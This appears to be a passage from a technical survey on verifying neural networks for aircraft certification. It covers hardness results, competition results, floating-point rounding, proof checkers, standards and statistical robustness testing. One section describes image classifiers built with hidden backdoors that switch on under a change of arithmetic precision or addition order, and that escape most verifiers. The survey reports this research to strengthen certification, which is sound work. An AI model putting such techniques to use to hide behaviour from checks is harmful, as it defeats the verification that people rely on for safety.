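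When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017, an SMT solver that they tried on aircraft collision avoidance, they used a counterexample as evidence for a "yes", since checking it takes one run of the network. Sälzer and Lange noticed that the counterexample might contain numbers too long to write down in a reasonable time. They instead used a list of which units are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly solve the linear program that remains. They also showed that this repairs the original argument, because any problem with a counterexample must have one that is short enough.

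To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, researchers translate logic puzzles into networks. The usual puzzle is 3-SAT, which gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other choice, exactly as the clause requires. Inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a way to rule those out. One way is to require that a − ReLU(2a − 1) equals 0, which between 0 and 1 is true only at the two ends. A network that contains all the clauses then has an input satisfying every condition if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle too, and after decades of trying nobody has found a method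 that is.

The assessor asks whether the property holds for every input, which is the opposite of asking whether a counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies the assessor's question as coNP-complete, meaning that the opposite question is NP-complete. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known kind of proof is similarly short for every true property.

Restricting the network does not help much:

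- One hidden layer and one output are enough to make the problem hard, as Sälzer and Lange showed. It becomes easy if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.
- *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for a single input between 0 and 1, if the network is deep and four units wide.
- Random noise in the weights does not remove the difficulty. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested the idea that hard cases depend on exact coincidences between weights. Under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every network, even after each weight has received a small random change.

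### What the hardness results mean for a project

These worst-case results rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every network, unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. Project planners therefore can't guarantee a proof or a counterexample by a certain date.

The results do not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim about typical networks. A quick, incomplete method can still prove a property, as linear relaxation did above with one unstable unit, but its bound is not guaranteed to be close to the true value. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's maximum output to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

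Froese and colleagues also worked out how the running time grows. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. With d inputs and m hidden layers of n units, the number of regions can grow as n to the power m·d. Under another standard assumption, going through all the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

The worst case can be far from what happens in practice. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each, so the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first posed the questions, some runs took days and others never finished.

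Branch and bound avoids checking most regions individually because a single bound can settle a huge number of them at once. Many combinations of active and inactive units are also impossible. For example, the stopping-distance network has three unstable units between 99 and 181 knots, but only four of their eight combinations can occur.

Even networks that encode logic problems are not always hard to verify. The competition includes 100 such networks, built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools each solved all of them. Much larger or more carefully chosen formulas would presumably be too hard for all four tools.

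### How far the tools reach

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) dismissed formal verifiers as slow and limited to small feed-forward ReLU networks, and chose a statistical method instead for landing aircraft by camera. The best evidence of how much has changed is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020.

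A query in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, most of them with a single graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an inconclusive result earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance, so the organisers generally accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

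The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, solving 3,164 queries (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months, and none of Vibecheck's answers in the main track was marked wrong. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

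A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It runs gradient descent and linear relaxation, then stops without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor and gave 14 wrong answers. So simple tools can give developers most of the benefit if they only want to find faults, but probably not if they need proofs.

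The table gives some of Ladner and colleagues' results for α,β-CROWN. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across an image, and a residual network adds shortcuts between its layers. A transformer also multiplies its internal values together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

| Subject | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Time limit per query | Solved |
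|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | About 6 minutes on average | 100% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
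| Traffic signs | Convolutional, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Large photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | About 20 minutes on average | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network had 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a few pixels to change. The transformers were about two thousand times smaller but were much harder to verify. For traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties. Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 199 came from six sets of image classifiers.

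On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but these queries could hardly expose a false one, because nearly all the images with a known counterexample had been removed.

The overall share of 94% is also a poor guide to a newcomer's likely success rate. Participants vote on which sets of queries enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24. Developers can tune their tools for each set. However, some sets are harder than ordinary use because their creators left out queries that simple methods could already prove.

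Progress from one year to the next is also hard to measure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported 2,575 solved queries for the winner, but that year's main track had only 16 benchmark sets. In both years the strongest tools combined linear relaxation on a graphics processor with branch and bound.

A less selective test comes from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that makes proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the rate varied a lot between networks. Two of them classify small photographs in which the value of each pixel may change by up to 2 steps out of 255:

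| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct and proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The standard network does better on completed proofs, but the wider network may be more robust. If every query that timed out concerned a true property, the totals would be about 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one. An authority that gives credit only for completed proofs would still have to prefer the standard network.

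## Trusting the verifier and the network that actually flies

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the aircraft runs a program that rounds many of its results. A proof therefore deserves certification credit only if the verifier is reliable and the formula it analysed is close enough to the program on board.

### How rounding can break a proof

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217. A computer working from left to right calculates

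16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

but gets the right answer, 1, if it does the subtraction first. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1 in either order. A verifier usually calculates its own bounds in floating point too, so rounding can affect both the proof and the network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point error matters in practice. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had proved robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the weakest point in the permitted set, and made tiny random changes around it until the running network output a different label.

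Jia and Rinard did this for five ways of computing the networks' convolutions, which made 320 cases. They found counterexamples in 82, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor, with the same weights and proofs, accounted for eight.

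These images were deliberately placed at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, and ordinary inputs will rarely have so little margin. An applicant might therefore prove robustness for ε = 0.1 but claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this fix because nothing limits how wrong such a verifier can be, and some networks magnify the errors.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Murray studied a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the top two scores can shrink as the input moves. If the gap at the sample is more than L·ε, no perturbation of size ε can change the label. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness.

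Even so, Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found none. Murray then added one million to the bias of every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

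Rounding seems to be a small risk for a normally trained network in single precision, but a serious one if the values inside the network are very large. A certifier that assumes exact real-number arithmetic can't distinguish the two cases.

### Networks that behave differently on different computers

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like the one above inside a digit classifier, so that a change in precision or in the order of addition would switch on a backdoor that cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One version changed its behaviour when the same graphics processor ran ten images at a time instead of one.

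They tried ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of backdoor:

| What triggers the backdoor | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 10 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested, so it is more of a theoretical worry. The precision result is harder to dismiss, because developers often change a network's precision when they deploy it.

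More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different function from the one the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues conclude that bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding. Matching these is realistic for a flight computer that always adds in the same order, but not for a processor that changes the order between runs.

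### Bugs and shared code

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to contain 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. A verifier that reports a proof for any of those cases must have a bug.

The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, another complete verifier. On one transformer, Marabou reported that it had proved all ten properties that Zhou and colleagues had designed to be false. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi, a commercial solver, but did not find the cause.

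α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that when a layer averages neighbouring values, each group starts where the last one ends. The library gave wrong bounds without warning when this was not true. Its developers have since fixed it.

This is a problem for an applicant who wants to run two verifiers and trust a proof if they agree, because these two agreed on a wrong answer. Verifiers still commonly share components. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck all list a Gurobi licence. The applicant would have to show that the two tools share no important code and that at least one of them accounts for rounding in the deployed network.

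The 2026 competition gives only a rough idea of how often verifiers are wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

Rounding also made the competition hard to judge. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output breaks the property only when the judges allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. An applicant and an authority would benefit from agreeing on a similar rule before the work starts.

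### Outward rounding

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the small two-input network with ε = 0.3, the upper limit on h2 was (11/12)·(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Rounding 11/12 down to three decimal places, 0.916, gives a limit of 1.0992 at x1 − x2 = 1.1, which is wrong because it is below the true value of 1.1. Rounding up to 0.917 gives 1.1004, which is slightly loose but safe.

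To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also allow for every rounding error that can occur when the network runs. This can greatly reduce how much it can prove. Murray found that GPUPoly, a verifier that makes such allowances, could prove almost nothing in single precision on four of five image classifiers.

Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding in the verifier but is slow. Calculating the limits on one photograph classifier's layers this way took tens of hours. Murray got almost identical results in 19.5 seconds by using double precision and tracking the largest possible rounding error.

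### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof certificate records the steps behind a proof, so that another program can check it. For the two-input network with ε = 0.45, where the verifier split the problem on h2, the certificate could contain:

| Case | Formula for y | Inequalities to add | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 active | 2·x2 | 2 × (x2 ≥ 0.05) | y ≥ 0.1 |
| h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≥ 0.55) and 1 × (x2 ≥ 0.05) | y ≥ 0.6 |

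A checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, that the inequalities add up to the formula for y, and that both conclusions rule out y ≤ 0. It does not need a record of how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers. If a rounding error had changed the first multiplier from 2 to 3, the sum would no longer match the formula and the checker would reject the proof.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed certificates of this kind in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and Marabou can now produce them. Each certificate is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. Checking one mostly means walking through the tree and adding linear expressions. If a branch fails the check, another proof-producing solver can redo just that branch.

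The proof checker also has to be correct. Marabou's checker was part of Marabou itself. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described a separate checker with exact arithmetic, written in Imandra, a system in which developers can both run a program and prove it correct. The proof of that checker's correctness was unfinished at the time, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have since produced the first certified checker for network verification. The 2025 paper describes direct verification of a mature verifier as "close to infeasible".

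Certificates can be large, since a proof that needed a million cases has a million branches to store and check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is an example of research on making them smaller. Marabou's certificates also cover only piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. The competition does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

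### Qualifying the checker instead of the verifier

Of these remedies, proof certificates give an applicant the best argument for not qualifying the whole verifier. DO-330 calls for qualification only when a tool's output goes unchecked, and here a qualified checker would examine every proof. Developers can confirm counterexamples by running the network, and inconclusive results earn no certification credit.

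The applicant would still have to qualify the checker and any code that translates the network and the property into the constraints the checker reads, but this should be much less work than qualifying the verifier. The developer could also update the verifier or change its settings without repeating the qualification, and it would matter little if an AI tool had written the verifier, as one did for Vibecheck.

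*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) similarly argues that, in formal verification, proving the checker correct replaces proving the verifier correct. The paper does not discuss DO-330, so an applicant would need the authority to agree that the same reasoning applies to qualification.

Without certificates, the applicant would have to qualify the verifier, which means testing it on problems with known answers. Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples would be useful for this, as would the competition's 100 logic networks, half of which were designed to have a counterexample. Passing such tests would be good evidence, but the auto_LiRPA bug appeared only with an unusual layer setting, and a test set can easily omit such settings.

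### What changes when the network moves to the aircraft

A certificate for the trained network only proves a property of a mathematical formula. To run the network on board, developers may quantise it (store its numbers with fewer digits), merge layers, reorder sums or move it to a different kind of processor.

The stopping-distance network shows how much this can matter. In single precision it makes no rounding errors at all, because its weights are whole numbers and the sensor reports multiples of 1/64 knot, so every intermediate result fits in 24 digits. Half precision keeps only 11 digits and can't store a number above 65,504. At 181 knots the network has to calculate

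1,810 − 32,800 + 64,000 − 31,200

The exact answer is 1,810 m. With the same weights, a processor using half precision gets 1,824 m if it works from left to right. If it adds the two positive numbers first, their sum of 65,810 is too large for half precision and the result is infinity.

The ISO/IEC series covers these changes in subclause 7.4 of Part 2, which describes changes of arithmetic and reordered expressions. Under the draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the assessment "shall" consider, where applicable, the change of arithmetic in each operator and the effect of reordering. The draft only recommends, with a "should", statistical methods to check that a new arithmetic or technology does not break the thresholds from the verification stage, and sampling could easily miss rare failures like the ones Jia and Rinard found.

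EASA's *Concept Paper* is stricter. Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that conversion must preserve and verifies that it does. IMP-09 and IMP-10 call for stability and robustness evidence from the inference model. A proof about the trained model alone does not meet these objectives, so the applicant must either repeat the proof on the inference model or show that the two models are close enough for it to apply to both.

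A mismatch can also arise before deployment, if the verifier reads an exported copy of the network that differs from the original. *TorchLean* (2026) avoids this by running and verifying the network from a single mathematical description.

### Checking that the margin exceeds the error

Let f be the trained network's margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus that of its closest rival, and let g be the same margin in the deployed network. Suppose the assessor has shown that

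f(x) ≥ m for every x in D

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every x in D

Then g(x) is at least m − e, so the property also holds for the deployed network if m is greater than e.

Suppose the developer converts the two-input network to fixed-point arithmetic that rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 1/8. Each input can change by up to 1/16, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each change by up to 1/8. Adding the two worst cases gives e = 0.25, but y can change by at most 0.125, because it equals either 2·x2 or x1 + x2.

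| ε | Exact margin m | m − 0.25 | m − 0.125 | Does the deployed network pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.275 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.075 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.025 | No |

With ε = 0.45, the input (1, 0.05) becomes (1, 0) and y falls to zero, so the proof about the trained network no longer holds. With ε = 0.4, the network is fine, but showing this requires the tighter error limit.

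The limit e has to hold over the whole domain, but the before-and-after test that EASA allows gives only the largest difference among the inputs tested. Here, a test at the sample input (1, 0.5) would show no difference, because both numbers are already multiples of 1/8.

For larger networks, Murray works out the error layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds some of its own, and the method also checks that no value can overflow. The network passes for a given sample if, against every rival label,

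deployed margin at the sample − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the sample, and E₂ bounds it at any permitted perturbation. The check needs both because L applies only to exact arithmetic, so the assessor starts from the deployed network's score at the sample, reasons about the exact network, and then returns to the deployed network at the perturbed input.

The check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows how much the check reduced the percentage of test inputs that the certifier could approve in single precision. For the last column, Murray tightened the error limits by also running each network in double precision.

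| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Results for the photographs are poor mainly because the inputs are large compared with the perturbation, which makes the possible rounding error large too. A character-recognition network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points. In half precision, the method could not certify any input for any network. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant but not the Python program that applies it, so an applicant would still have to qualify that program.

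Another approach is to analyse the deployed code directly, as Airbus does with some of its conventional software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested this using general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. CBMC was the most successful, with 375 right answers and 69 wrong ones in its best configuration. ESBMC's best configuration gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems, mostly running out of time or memory.

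Removing the rounding altogether may be the best approach for a small avionics function. Jia and Rinard suggest quantising a network so coarsely that the software can round away any numerical error. If a network uses only whole numbers and none of its sums can overflow, it gives the same answer on any processor and in any order of addition. A verifier can then analyse exactly the function that flies, but the developer has to retrain or retest the network to make sure it is still accurate enough.

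## Estimating robustness from samples

When a verifier runs out of time, the assessor can still run the network on many inputs and count the failures. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers this kind of testing. ISO/IEC describes the draft's rare-event methods as "not sound", but able to "explore the entire input space" and provide counterexamples. "Explore" here means that samples can come from anywhere in the domain, although they may not reach every point. A counterexample found by sampling is as conclusive as one from a verifier, but a run without failures only supports an upper bound on the failure rate for inputs drawn in the same way.

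### The measures in the draft

One measure of robustness is how much the network's performance drops under a perturbation, such as random noise or a deliberate attack. The assessor scores the network in normal conditions and again under the perturbation, and the network passes if the drop is below a threshold. ISO/IEC considers this measure especially useful for conditions outside the intended domain, such as Austrian speech for a system designed for German as spoken in Germany.

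This measure can miss a fault that is present in both conditions. Suppose all landing speeds from 100 to 180 knots are equally likely, and an estimate counts as wrong if it is off by more than 50 m. The stopping-distance network is wrong on 2.34% of landings, both with a perfect sensor and with one that randomly reads up to one knot high or low. The noise moves as many readings out of the dip as into it, so the drop is zero and the network passes.

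A targeted test is better at finding the dip. The assessor changes each input in a defined way and counts how often the output breaks an expected rule. If the assessor raises every reading by one knot and applies the earlier sensitivity limit of 30 m, about 3.6% of landings fail. The network would therefore pass if the allowed failure rate were 5%, but not if it were 1%.

The assessor can also choose a probability distribution for the inputs and estimate how likely a violation is. The network passes if this probability is below a critical value. ISO/IEC also mentions measures of the network's uncertainty for the same purpose, such as how much its output varies when units are randomly switched off. These measures are weaker evidence, since a network can be consistently wrong.

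ISO/IEC recommends two further measures only for comparing models, not as absolute assessments. The first estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's decision. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, point out that an earlier estimator of this kind often gave a "lower bound" larger than a perturbation already known to change the decision. The second measures how curved the set of outputs is, on the theory that simpler shapes indicate a more robust network.

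### Thresholds and data

Assessors should normally set the thresholds when the project begins. If they do not, the draft requires them to do so during design, taking the network's baseline performance into account. This allows a developer to choose a threshold that the network already meets.

Each part of the domain has its own threshold. With a limit of 5%, for example, the stopping-distance network would pass on the range as a whole but fail between 140 and 150 knots, where it is wrong on almost 19% of landings. Assessors must justify how they divide the domain, and must test perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations.

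The data for normal conditions must represent the intended domain. To study a perturbation, the assessor can alter that data automatically, collect pairs of inputs that differ only in the perturbation, or compare two separate data sets. Separate sets are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the clear images come from one airport and the foggy ones from another, the difference in performance may have little to do with fog.

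### How many trials a target needs

If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n trials without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. One failure in the n trials raises this bound to about 4.7/n.

| Target per trial | Trials needed without a failure | Time to record as many frames at 30 per second |
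|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 100 seconds |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3.2 years |

The last column makes the task look much easier than it is, because video frames are not independent trials. A camera records 108,000 frames an hour, but neighbouring frames show the same runway in the same light. If an approach takes two minutes, 300,000 frames cover only 83 landings. In the extreme case, all the frames of an approach succeed or fail together, so the test has 83 trials and the 95% bound is 3.6% per landing.

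The chance of an error in a flight hour depends on the error rate per frame, the number of frames and whether errors cluster. At 10⁻⁵ per frame, a camera running continuously at 30 frames per second produces about 1.08 wrong frames an hour on average. If the errors are independent, about two-thirds of hours contain at least one. If they come in runs of 3,600 frames, only about one hour in 3,300 contains the start of a run, but each run lasts two minutes. Software that combines several frames can remove isolated errors but not a long run. If any single wrong frame could cause a catastrophe, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame.

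In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through this conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network examines 12 images, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability 0.1, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target.

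The images are not independent, however, so Pai uses this calculation only to set requirements and rules it out for verifying them. If the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none, it can still meet the requirement of 0.1 per image while the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target. An assessor should therefore count missed signs as well as missed images. Showing directly that the system meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs without a miss.

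### Simulating rare failures

When the assessor can generate inputs on a computer, there are faster methods than waiting for a failure. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare failure in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score how close each comes to violating the property.
2. Keep the worst 10% and copy them until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the score the worst 10% had reached.
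4. Repeat until the property fails, then multiply the fractions kept at each stage.

If each stage keeps a tenth of the inputs, estimating the probability of a 10⁻⁹ event takes about nine stages. Webb and colleagues tried splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Splitting found a counterexample to all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling missed eight of them, despite using ten billion samples and taking about three minutes per property.

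Splitting needs scores that worsen as inputs approach a failure. The stopping-distance network's error is zero everywhere outside the dip, so it doesn't show which inputs are close to the dip. If the dip were much narrower, splitting would do little better than plain sampling.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns a related method into a pass/fail test of whether the failure probability is below a threshold p. The number of network runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p. In one configuration, a test for p = 10⁻¹⁰ at 99% confidence takes at most 64 steps of about 40 runs each, or about 2,600 runs, compared with 46 billion plain trials.

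Tit and colleagues compared the test with a complete verifier on 225 cases from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved, but also nine that it had rejected. They attribute these nine errors to a critical probability that was not low enough, but they had set it at 10⁻⁵⁰. With five inputs, that corresponds to a box whose sides are a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems more likely that the random moves never reached the failing regions. The guarantee assumes that each new sample is independent of the others, which is only approximately true after a limited number of moves.

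### Proposals for certification

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), an early aerospace proposal, checks individual outputs during operation instead of certifying the whole network. It runs the network on random variations of each input and counts how many keep the original label. If the count is below the threshold for that label, it refers the output to a person.

Katz and colleagues tested the monitor on two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, using 1,000 variations per image. On one of the networks, it caught 88% to 99% of the deliberately altered images, depending on the class, while the comparison method caught 43% to 57%. But the monitor accepted only 51% of the genuine cat pictures and 56% of the genuine dog pictures, so a person would have had to check many correct answers. Katz and colleagues concluded that the results as a whole did not meet aerospace certification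 standards. They had removed every image that the networks originally misclassified, so the test does not show whether the monitor catches ordinary mistakes.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a whole-network certificate that regulators in any industry could use. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of perturbations ε. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the network passes if the bound is no higher than δ. An advantage is that the authority must state what risk it accepts before anyone sees the results.

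The calculation uses two existing tools. *RoMA* (2021) estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification. It records the highest score of any wrong label for each perturbed input, tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they do not. It then estimates the misclassification probability from the tail of the fitted curve. *gRoMA* (2023) averages the results over many inputs from one category and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

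Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact counts on small ACAS Xu networks in less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. This is encouraging for common failures but is weak evidence about very rare ones. If one perturbation in 10,000 causes a failure that does not fit the curve, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such case about 90% of the time, and the normality test could easily pass.

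Their main example is a car's emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They divide the risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. This is a proof of concept without measured results, and there are several problems with applying it:

- **The units do not match.** The tools estimate a probability per perturbed image, but the target is per hour. At 30 images a second, 10⁻⁹ per image allows about 10⁻⁴ wrong images per hour.
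- **The sample is far too large.** Hoeffding's margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Pai needs 26,393 independent samples for a margin of 0.012. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or some 73,000 years at a million images a second.
- **The sample leaves out existing errors.** The procedure starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so pedestrians it already misses do not count towards the failure rate.

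Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault. Their framework could be useful for less demanding targets, but it does not yet give aircraft manufacturers a practical way to demonstrate 10⁻⁹.

### When operation differs from the sample

If a change in procedures moved all landings into the range from 138 to 144 knots, the stopping-distance network's failure rate would rise from 2.34% to 31%, even though neither the network nor its domain had changed.

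If no input is more than k times as likely in operation as it was in the sample, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of k. Here k is 80/6, or about 13. But the assessor has to know k, and there is no such limit if operation includes inputs that the sample could never have contained.

| Evidence | Inputs stay in the domain but their frequencies change | Inputs leave the domain |
|---|---|---|
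| Performance drop | Holds only for the mixtures of conditions compared | Holds only for outside conditions the assessor sampled |
| Pass rate or violation probability | Failure rate can rise by up to k | No guarantee |
| DEM | Still checks every output, but its error rates may change | Thresholds may no longer work |
| Levy and Perl's certificate | Needs new weights, and new samples if conditions within a category change | Void |
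| Proof | Still holds | No guarantee |

Levy and Perl suggest an onboard monitor that switches to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range. ISO/IEC's draft requires regular checks in service, using new representative data and the original thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk. These checks can reveal a large change, but they need as many independent trials as the original test to confirm a very low failure rate.

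### Combining samples with proofs

An assessor can prove the property where possible and sample the rest. If region i accounts for a share wᵢ of operation and has a failure probability of at most pᵢ, then

overall failure probability ≤ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

and every proved region contributes zero. Suppose the developer repairs the stopping-distance network, and a verifier proves that it is accurate everywhere except between 140 and 142 knots, where the verifier times out. Those speeds make up 2.5% of landings. With 300 trials there and no failures, the bound is 1% in that region and 0.025% overall. Sampling the whole range would take 12,000 trials to get the same result.

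The proof reduces the number of trials by a factor of 40, but reaching 10⁻⁹ would still take 75 million. The result also depends on the unproved region's 2.5% share of landings. If landings moved to between 138 and 144 knots, that share would rise to a third and the overall bound to 0.33%.

Sampling can also show where to spend a verifier's time. Tit and colleagues ran their test and a fast, incomplete verifier on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

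| Largest change to each pixel | Proved robust | Passed the sampling test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of robust images lies between the two columns, because the sampling test rejects an image only after finding a real counterexample. With a change of 0.06, 7% of the images have already failed and need no further work. A slower, complete verifier could be used on the 65% that passed the sampling test but have not been proved robust.

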